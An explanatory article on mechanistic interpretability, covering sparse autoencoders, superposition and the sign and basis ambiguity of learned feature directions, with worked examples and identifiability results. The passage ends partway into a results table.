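# How interpretability methods select features, and why the sign and basis of a learned direction are ambiguous

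## Activations, directions and dictionaries of features

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers often break the numbers inside the network into pieces, hoping that each piece stands for something a person could name, such as French text or a particular bridge. The pieces are directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a method has to select some of them from infinitely many candidates. This is hard because a direction and its exact opposite often fit the data equally well, and two quite different sets of directions often do too.

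### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called the layer's activation.

The layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, pass information to one another through a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as its input and adds its output to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, which is few compared with the number of neurons whose outputs it carries. A typical MLP layer (the part of a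 transformer block that works on one position at a time) has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation at a place where the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, the axes of the space have a special role there. No such function is applied within the residual stream, so in theory one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, the stream's axes do stand out in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage,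 Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network is supposed to represent. The usual assumption about its form is the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has a direction, a unit vector in activation space, and the contributions of different features add up:

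x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The step from strengths to activation is linear, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features can be complicated non-linear functions of the text.

The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one, so this evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. Counterexamples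 count against the strong form. For example, several language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Such cases can't refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of those the hypothesis covers.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. How researchers define a feature can greatly affect the result, as experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello show. Researchers trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a label from an activation, to read the board from the model's activations. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when they labelled discs "black" or "white", and 99% when they labelled the same discs "mine" or "yours".

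### More features than dimensions

Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

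Superposition is one proposed cause. On this account a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, fits three features into a plane, with directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We estimate each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. This gives 2, −1 and −1, while the true strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The two errors come from the overlap between directions, and because both are negative, ReLU sets them to 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three features are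 equally strong, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), which no decoder can distinguish from an input with no features.

The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues quantify this with an even tighter case, in which two features share a single number that one raises and the other lowers. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, a readout with ReLU accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

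Elhage, Hume and their co-workers showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always present, it represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly absent, networks of this kind began to store extra ones, at first in pairs whose directions were exact negatives of each other.

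Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features lie along the two neuron axes and we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and do not overlap. Some critics argue that researchers have mistaken this kind of situation for superposition.

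### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from the activations alone. A set of directions for this purpose is a dictionary, each direction in it is an atom, and the list of weights that rebuilds one activation from the atoms is that activation's code. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large sample of another network's activations. In the notation of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it consists of two equations:

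z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x. It multiplies the result by a matrix W, which gives one number for each atom, a column of the decoder matrix D. There are usually many more atoms than x has coordinates. The function σ then sets most of those numbers to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each atom by its weight in z, sums the results, and adds b back. A latent is one atom together with the rule that sets its weight.

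Training adjusts W, D and b to make a loss small. In its classic form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second term penalizes the total size of the weights, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The atoms need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms, without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents this by multiplying each weight in the penalty by the length of its atom.

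Three choices of σ are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to make the code sparse.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

With TopK, the researcher sets the number of non-zero weights, L0, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the sparsity penalty and trains on squared error alone. However, each latent's weight then depends on the values of all the others. JumpReLU computes each latent's weight independently, which is why *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) switches to it after training with TopK.

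The three directions in the plane can serve as the atoms of a toy dictionary, with each row of W equal to the matching atom and b set to zero. For the activation (2, 0), ReLU gives the code (2, 0, 0), which has an L0 of 1 and reconstructs the activation exactly. For the activation that mixes features 1 and 2, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is half as long as the activation and the squared error is 0.25.

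Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features". Shi and colleagues rightly keep the two words apart, because it has to be established whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

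### Directions from labelled examples

Someone who already knows which feature to look for can skip the dictionary. Collect activations from inputs that have the property and from inputs that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of positive examples) − (mean of negative examples)

The difference in means needs no training, but it does need labels. *MAxBench* (2026) notes that a direction for "animal" requires texts about animals and texts without them. The method also finds directions only for the labeled concepts, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody thought of.

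Even with labelled examples, the direction found for a concept depends on the method. Suppose that a concept raises the first coordinate of an activation by 1, and that random noise adds the same amount to both coordinates. With enough examples, the difference in means is (1, 0), which is how the activation moves when the concept appears. The best linear probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses terms from neuroimaging, calling a direction like the difference in means a pattern and one like the probe a filter. Its results on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. This supports using the difference in means to specify a concept, though a filter could still be better for detecting one.

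The same vector can be used in two ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment on how language models refuse requests. The researchers who ran the experiment computed one difference in means. They added this vector to activations, an intervention that depends on its length and sign. They also removed the activations' component along the vector's line, which doesn't depend on either. Both interventions worked, and both counted as evidence for one "refusal direction".

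### The selection problem

Without labels, the choice is much wider. For any dictionary D and invertible matrix B, replacing D with DB and every code z with B⁻¹z leaves the product Dz unchanged. The reconstruction is therefore identical, although the new atoms may look nothing like the old ones. Yao and colleagues observe that penalizing each weight separately reduces this freedom to reordering the atoms and flipping their signs. That result concerns only exact symmetries of the penalty, so two unrelated dictionaries might still score about equally well on actual data.

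Researchers use several criteria to choose between dictionaries. Reconstruction error measures how much of each activation a dictionary accounts for, and sparsity measures how few atoms it uses to do so. Researchers can also judge a latent by how well a short description in words predicts when it is active, or by what the model does differently after someone changes the activation along the latent's atom. Another option is to use the network's own neurons as the units. Bricken and colleagues combined criteria. They wanted latents that had understandable causes and effects and that together explained a significant part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

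A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the criterion determine it, apart from changes declared trivial in advance. Nelson and colleagues define a version of this for SAEs that compares two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering and sign-flipping of the second one's atoms brings both its dictionary and its codes within a small tolerance of the first one's. They compare runs with each other because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Agreement is necessary for both runs to be correct, but it isn't sufficient, because both could make the same mistake. Recovering a true dictionary is harder. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), it requires strong structural assumptions even when the data contain no noise.

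The sign of a direction matters when researchers want to push a model towards honesty and away from its opposite, even though the definition treats a flipped sign as trivial. Principal component analysis, which finds the line along which data vary most, does not determine this sign. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes taking pairs of inputs that differ in a concept, subtracting one activation from the other in each pair, centring the differences on their mean, and computing the first principal component v. If three of the centred differences have projections of 3, −1 and −2 onto v, they have projections of −3, 1 and 2 onto −v. The squares are the same, so the variance is the same, and v and −v fit the criterion equally well. To resolve this sign ambiguity, researchers have to go back to labelled examples and pick the orientation that gives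 most of the positive ones the higher score. The difference in means does not have this ambiguity, because the labels determine which average to subtract from which.

Basis ambiguity can occur in just two dimensions. Suppose one dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same atoms rotated by 45°, approximately (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 3) has the code (1, 3) in the first dictionary and approximately (2.83, 1.41) in the second. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, using two atoms each.

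## What reconstruction error leaves undecided

Reconstruction error depends on a dictionary and its codes only through the activation that they rebuild. Any invertible matrix A therefore turns one dictionary into another that is just as good:

Dz = (DA⁻¹)(Az)

The reconstruction error is the same for D and DA⁻¹ on every input, so more data cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. Requiring every atom to have length 1 removes only the freedom to change the atoms' lengths, because one can rescale the columns of DA⁻¹ to length 1 and adjust the codes to match.

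Suppose that a network has two features, that their directions are the axes of a plane, and that only two activations ever occur, (3, 0) and (0, 2). Each of these dictionaries rebuilds both activations exactly:

| Atoms | Code for (3, 0) | Code for (0, 2) | L0 | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard axes: (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Axes turned by 45°: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | (2.12, −2.12) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 and 2 | 4.24 and 2.83 |
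| Negated axes: (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, −2) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 |

Both measures of sparsity favour the standard axes over the turned ones, but they can't distinguish the standard axes from the negated ones, because a count of non-zero weights and a sum of absolute values both ignore sign. A rule against negative weights would exclude the negated axes, and *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) assumes non-negative codes for this reason. The preference for the standard axes also depends on the data. For example, the activation (2, 2) needs two of the standard atoms but only one of the turned ones. Under suitable conditions, the sparsity requirement, not the reconstruction error, determines a single dictionary.

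The turned dictionary loses no information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that a linear probe with access to the whole code works equally well after a rotation, because one can rotate the probe's coefficients to match. This guarantee does not extend to a probe that reads a single latent. In the example, the strength of the first feature is the first weight of the standard code, but in the turned code it is 0.71 times the difference between the two weights. Each turned latent has a non-zero weight on both activations, so neither latent represents a single feature.

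When there are fewer atoms than dimensions, reconstruction error can determine which subspace the atoms span. In a linear autoencoder, which is an SAE without the function σ, the rebuilt activations all lie in that subspace, so the error is at least the variance outside it. The best k atoms therefore span the k perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, called the principal directions. If the variances along three such directions are 9, 4 and 1, two atoms can reduce the average error to 1, and any two atoms that span the plane of the first two directions achieve this. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that linear autoencoders learn the right subspace but cannot learn the principal directions within it. With as many atoms as dimensions, the atoms can span the whole space, and zero error shows only that they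 do. SAEs usually have far more atoms than dimensions.

### Principal components and factors

To reduce the ambiguity, one has to assume something about the atoms or the codes. The only ambiguity left is then among the choices of A that keep the assumption true.

Researchers impose the mild assumption that encoder and decoder weights should be small by penalizing the sum of their squares. According to *PCAE* (2026), this reduces the allowed changes from all invertible maps to rotations and reflections. The penalty discourages stretching, but rotating or reflecting a set of vectors leaves the sum of their squared coordinates unchanged.

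Principal component analysis asks for more. Its atoms are perpendicular, and it picks them in order of variance. Suppose that the variances along the two axes of a plane are 9 and 1 and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is then

9 cos²θ + sin²θ

This expression is largest at 0° and 180°, so the method determines a line but not its sign. If both variances are 4, the expression becomes 4 cos²θ + 4 sin²θ, which equals 4 at every angle, so any pair of perpendicular directions works equally well. In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) compare the two cases to an ellipse, which has a long axis, and a circle, which looks the same after any rotation. They add that variances are rarely exactly equal in practice, so software may return the same rotated axes every time. Those axes could still result from chance variation in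 the sample.

Even when the principal components are unique, they may not be features. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) have the mean (1.5, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1.5, −1) and (−1.5, 1), which lie on a single line, so the first principal component is about (0.83, −0.55). Together with the mean, this one component reconstructs both activations exactly, although it mixes the two features with opposite signs.

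The same reservation applies to training methods that make an autoencoder find the principal components. One such method is nested dropout, which Wang and colleagues adapt for SAEs. It repeatedly cuts the code off after a random number of entries and penalizes the error in reconstructing the input from the remaining entries. This trains the first atom to reconstruct the input as well as possible alone, the first two as well as possible together, and so on. If the atoms are perpendicular, this recovers the principal components in order. Nested dropout removes the freedom to rotate by favoring high-variance directions, which is useful only if the features lie along them.

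Factor analysis, a method from psychometrics, instead makes an assumption about the codes. It models an activation as Dz plus noise, where the weights in z are uncorrelated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with variance 1. If Q is a rotation, the weights in Qz are also uncorrelated Gaussians with variance 1, so DQ⁻¹ and Qz satisfy the same assumption and produce data with the same distribution as D and z. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) explains that stretching is not allowed because it would change the variance, which the model has fixed.

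Counting also shows the problem. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is completely determined by its variances and covariances. In ten dimensions there are 55 of these, too few to determine the 100 entries of a square dictionary. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

Psychometricians have long dealt with this by rotating the factors after estimating them, often with a rule called varimax. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the practice had no theoretical justification until 2023, when Rohe and Zeng proved that principal component analysis followed by varimax recovers the true factors if they have a certain heavy-tailed distribution. This assumption replaces the Gaussian one, which had left the rotation undetermined.

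### Independent components

Independent component analysis assumes that the weights, called sources, are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. Independence is stronger than a lack of correlation. Suppose two independent sources each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, so the data are the four corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45° gives the points (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated and have the same variances as before. But whenever one is non-zero the other is zero, so they are not independent, and the assumption excludes this rotation.

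One can recover the original sources by looking for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes. This works because, loosely speaking, sums of independent variables are more Gaussian than the variables themselves. In the example, each original source takes two values with equal probability, while each turned coordinate takes the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which is closer to a Gaussian distribution.

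Independence cannot identify the original directions of two Gaussian sources with equal variance, because every rotation in their plane produces two independent Gaussians again. A single Gaussian source doesn't cause this problem. A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s implies that if two different linear mixtures of independent sources are themselves independent, any source that contributes to both must be Gaussian. A rotation that mixes a Gaussian source with a non-Gaussian one therefore always produces dependent outputs.

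Some ambiguity remains under every such assumption. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists the remaining ambiguities: reordering the sources, multiplying a source by any non-zero number while dividing its atom by the same number, and moving a constant from a source into the offset. None of these changes makes the sources dependent. Fixing each source's variance at 1 settles its scale but not its sign, because −s has the same variance as s and is equally independent of the other sources.

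This is a much better result than factor analysis provides, and it does not depend on reconstruction error. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider as many sources as dimensions, so every candidate dictionary explains all of the variance. The assumptions are demanding, though. Forré proves that the sources can be recovered even when Gaussian noise with any covariance is added to the data, but only if the atoms are linearly independent, which rules out having more features than dimensions. Features in language are also rarely statistically independent, because a text about one subject is usually not about another.

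### Explained variance

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as a score called explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation and x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative score means it does worse. Dividing by the variance makes scores comparable across layers whose activations differ in size.

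The score depends on the dictionary only through x̂, so it has all the ambiguities of reconstruction error. It can even be higher for the wrong direction. For the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), the mean squared distance from the average is 3.25. With the average as the offset and (1, 0) as the only atom, the squared error is 1 for each activation, and the score is 0.69. Replacing that atom with the mixed direction (0.83, −0.55) raises the score to 1.

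In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs with larger dictionaries recover the true feature directions when they explain much of the variance. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations with an average of 20 features present in each. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its atoms. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them.

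In a second test, some features were much rarer than others, as researchers find in practice. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common, because a feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. The most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so missing a rare feature barely reduces the variance an SAE explains.

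A score of 71% is in the range that researchers have accepted for real models, though a sceptic might not consider it high. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose atoms were restricted, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. At an L0 of 160, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions explained 79%, and one whose atoms were fixed at those directions explained 58%.

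The 79% figure still leaves considerable room for learning, because an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the start. The 58% figure is easier to interpret. Random atoms with a trained encoder explain more than half of the variance, so a score of that size is not evidence of learned directions. The gap between 58% and 85% shows that training the atoms improves the reconstruction, but not whether it does so by finding features.

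Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction of highest variance at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text. An SAE trained on reconstruction used 593 latents to represent this direction, while a variant trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### Low error with the wrong directions

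A non-negative code rules out the turned axes in the table, where one weight is −2.12, but if there are spare latents, zero reconstruction error still doesn't guarantee that the atoms match the features. For example, the atoms could be (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with each row of the encoder equal to its atom. For (3, 0) the encoder computes 2.12, 2.12 and −2.12. ReLU sets the last value to zero, and the first two atoms rebuild (3, 0) exactly. The first and third atoms do the same for (0, 2), so the error is zero even though no atom points along either feature.

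Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this is a general problem. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that features are so rare that they mostly appear alone. The loss is then close to a sum with one term per feature, and that sum is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature's direction. This gives one vector equation per feature. With more latents than features, the equations have many solutions, some of which contain none of the true feature directions.

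Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero error. In another of the paper's examples, one latent responds to two features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second latent is never active. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This improved recovery in their tests, but it relies on information that reconstruction doesn't provide.

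In these cases the correct dictionary is at least among those with the lowest reconstruction error, but it isn't when the SAE may use too few latents. Suppose that two features often occur together, giving the activation (1, 1), and that only one latent may be active. The true atom (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 1, while the mixed atom (0.71, 0.71) leaves none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, measured this effect on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, and a trained SAE with mixed latents had 2.73. They also prove that the correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training that starts from it will move away. With an L0 of 11, training found the right features.

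Even on new data, the autoencoder with the lower reconstruction error may be the one that finds less of the structure. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses data with two hidden directions. The first has extra variance. The second has no more variance than the noise, and its strength depends on that of the first but is uncorrelated with it, as when one is the square of the other minus a constant. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit finds only the first direction. With a suitable non-linear function, the autoencoder's weights line up partly with both, but its error on new data is necessarily higher, because no method that reconstructs data along a single line can have a lower squared error than the first principal component.

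If two features always occur together in fixed proportion, the data contain only their combined direction. Reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one way of splitting that direction over another, so an autoencoder cannot separate the two features without further assumptions.

Theorems that guarantee recovery of the true features rely on further assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite one for a variant of the SAE, which holds if a particular statistical model generated the activations. They also cite an analysis of ordinary SAEs, in which the optimal solution contains the true features only under stringent sparsity. Applying either result to a language model requires showing that its activations meet the conditions, or that the result still holds when they don't, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show either.

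## How sparsity picks out a dictionary, and when the choice is unique

Requiring few active atoms removes the freedom to rotate a dictionary, because most rotated dictionaries need more atoms to rebuild the same activations. Suppose three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and exactly two are present at a time, with varying strengths. Every activation then lies on one of three planes, each containing two axes. If a dictionary of three atoms can rebuild every activation using only two at a time, each pair of atoms must span a different one of these planes. Each atom belongs to two pairs, so it lies in two of the planes, which share only one axis. The atoms must therefore lie along the axes, although each can point either way.

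Sparsity picks out a unique dictionary only if enough combinations of features occur. If the first two features always appear together and the third never appears, all activations lie on one plane, and any two atoms that span the plane represent them equally well.

More than one dictionary may fit the data and meet the sparsity requirement, and even with a fixed dictionary, an activation may have several sparse codes. Researchers need a unique dictionary to list a network's features, and unique codes to tell which features are present in a particular text.

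### Unique codes for a fixed dictionary

The classical condition for unique codes uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m non-zero weights each. If two different codes z and z′ of this kind gave the same activation, then D(z − z′) would be 0, and z − z′ would have at most 2m non-zero weights. Some set of 2m or fewer atoms would therefore be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

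A dictionary of three atoms in a plane shows what happens when the condition fails. Let f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, where α is greater than −1. Rearranging gives

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

With α = 1, f₃ is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41, so scaling it to length 1 gives the atom (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can then be coded as (1, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1.41). Both codes have an L0 of 2, zero reconstruction error and no negative weights, so none of these criteria distinguishes them. The spark is 3, because any two of the atoms are linearly independent but all three together are not. A spark of 3 guarantees unique codes with one active atom, but not with two.

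The spark condition concerns exact reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve. The atoms (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are linearly independent, but each rebuilds almost the same activation, so an error of 0.01 is enough to hide which one is active. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

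Here δ is less than 1, and the condition has to hold for every z with at most 2m non-zero weights. If two codes with m non-zero weights each reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the codes differ by at most about 0.28.

Neither condition is practical to check exactly for a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues note that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A simpler test uses only pairs of atoms. If every pair has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2m − 1), any 2m atoms are linearly independent. For 40 active atoms this limit is 0.013, but any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute similarity of at least 0.03, so no dictionary of that size can pass. Shi and colleagues point out that restricted isometry can hold at much higher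 L0 than tests on pairs allow, so failing the test doesn't show that codes are ambiguous.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can still give unstable codes. A small version of their construction has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) can be written with a weight of 3 on each of the first two atoms, or about 2.24 on each of the last two. An encoder could use either pair for every activation in the plane. This existence proof doesn't establish how often trained SAEs have the problem, and its dictionary is very unlike a trained one, because all the atoms lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active atoms.

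### Breaking ties by description length

The three-atom tie has an approximate counterpart in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 16, the atoms f₁, f₂ and f₃ of latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 roughly satisfy f₃ = f₂ − αf₁ with α = 0.01. The published descriptions, which a language model wrote, associate the first two latents with symbols and the third with expressing inability. A reader relying on them would therefore explain the same activation differently depending on the code. But because α is so small, f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction, so the example mainly shows that near-duplicate atoms can have unrelated descriptions.

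One could break the tie with the sum of absolute weights, which is 2 for the first code in the worked example and 3.41 for the second. Choosing this sum over other measures of size is hard to justify, and different measures can rank codes differently. Weights of 2 and 2 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 3.2 and 0.5, but a larger sum of absolute weights. One could also accept whatever code the SAE's encoder produces, although a different encoder for the same dictionary might produce the other code.

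A more principled proposal is to prefer the code with the shorter description, measured by the number of bits needed to specify which atoms are active and how strongly. An efficient scheme gives more common values shorter messages, and a value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose that when f₁ is active, half of its weights are about 1 and an eighth are about 2. A weight of 1 then takes 1 bit and a weight of 2 takes 3 bits. If the two codes are otherwise equally long, the code that gives f₁ a weight of 1 is 2 bits shorter.

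Counting bits is less arbitrary than choosing a norm, because the frequencies come from data. It also justifies using the sum of absolute weights when active weights follow an exponential distribution. Each active weight then takes a constant number of bits plus a multiple of its size, so two codes with the same L0 differ in length only if their sums of absolute weights differ.

The result is still partly arbitrary because it depends on the precision a researcher chooses for the weights and on the chosen family of distributions. The frequencies also depend on which codes an encoder has used. If it had always rebuilt (1, 1) from f₁ and f₃, a weight of 2 on f₁ would be common, and the second code could be the shorter one. A convention can therefore give a shorter description just because the encoder already follows it.

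### Unique dictionaries

The argument about planes extends to dictionaries with thousands of atoms. Nelson and colleagues use a version of it to prove when two SAEs, trained separately on the same distribution, must agree. The theorem has four main conditions:

- **Approximate restricted isometry.** The isometry condition has to hold only for sets of atoms that are active on some pair of inputs. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible active sets, so checking all combinations is hopeless.
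- **Varied co-occurrence.** For every atom, some two active sets have that atom and no other in common. For every pair of atoms, there are also two active sets that share nothing and contain one atom each. No two atoms can therefore always occur together.
- **Varied strengths.** For each active set, the weights fill a region with positive volume, so the activations show the whole subspace that the set spans.
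- **Low error.** Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small ε.

Under these conditions, the two dictionaries and their codes match up to reordering and sign changes, with differences that shrink to zero as ε does. The proof first shows that each active set in one SAE corresponds to an active set in the other that spans nearly the same subspace. It then takes two sets that share only atom i. The corresponding sets in the other SAE also share exactly one atom, which must lie close to the line spanned by atom i. The sign remains undetermined because an atom and its negative span the same line.

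After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalized the main parts of the argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. This showed that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak. It guaranteed enough variety among activations that share an active set in one SAE, but the proof required it among activations that share an active set in both SAEs. The condition above is the corrected one.

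SAEs are far from meeting the low-error condition. With activations of length 1 and 40 active atoms, the theorem requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even with an ideal dictionary. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M had mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these SAEs, though it explains what could make SAEs agree.

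The experiments compare a standard TopK SAE with three modified versions. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the weights that are largest in absolute value, including negative ones. The second adds a penalty for departing from approximate isometry, and the third also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The true atoms in the artificial data were 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

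| SAE | Artificial data: squared error | Atom similarity | Overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error | Atom similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
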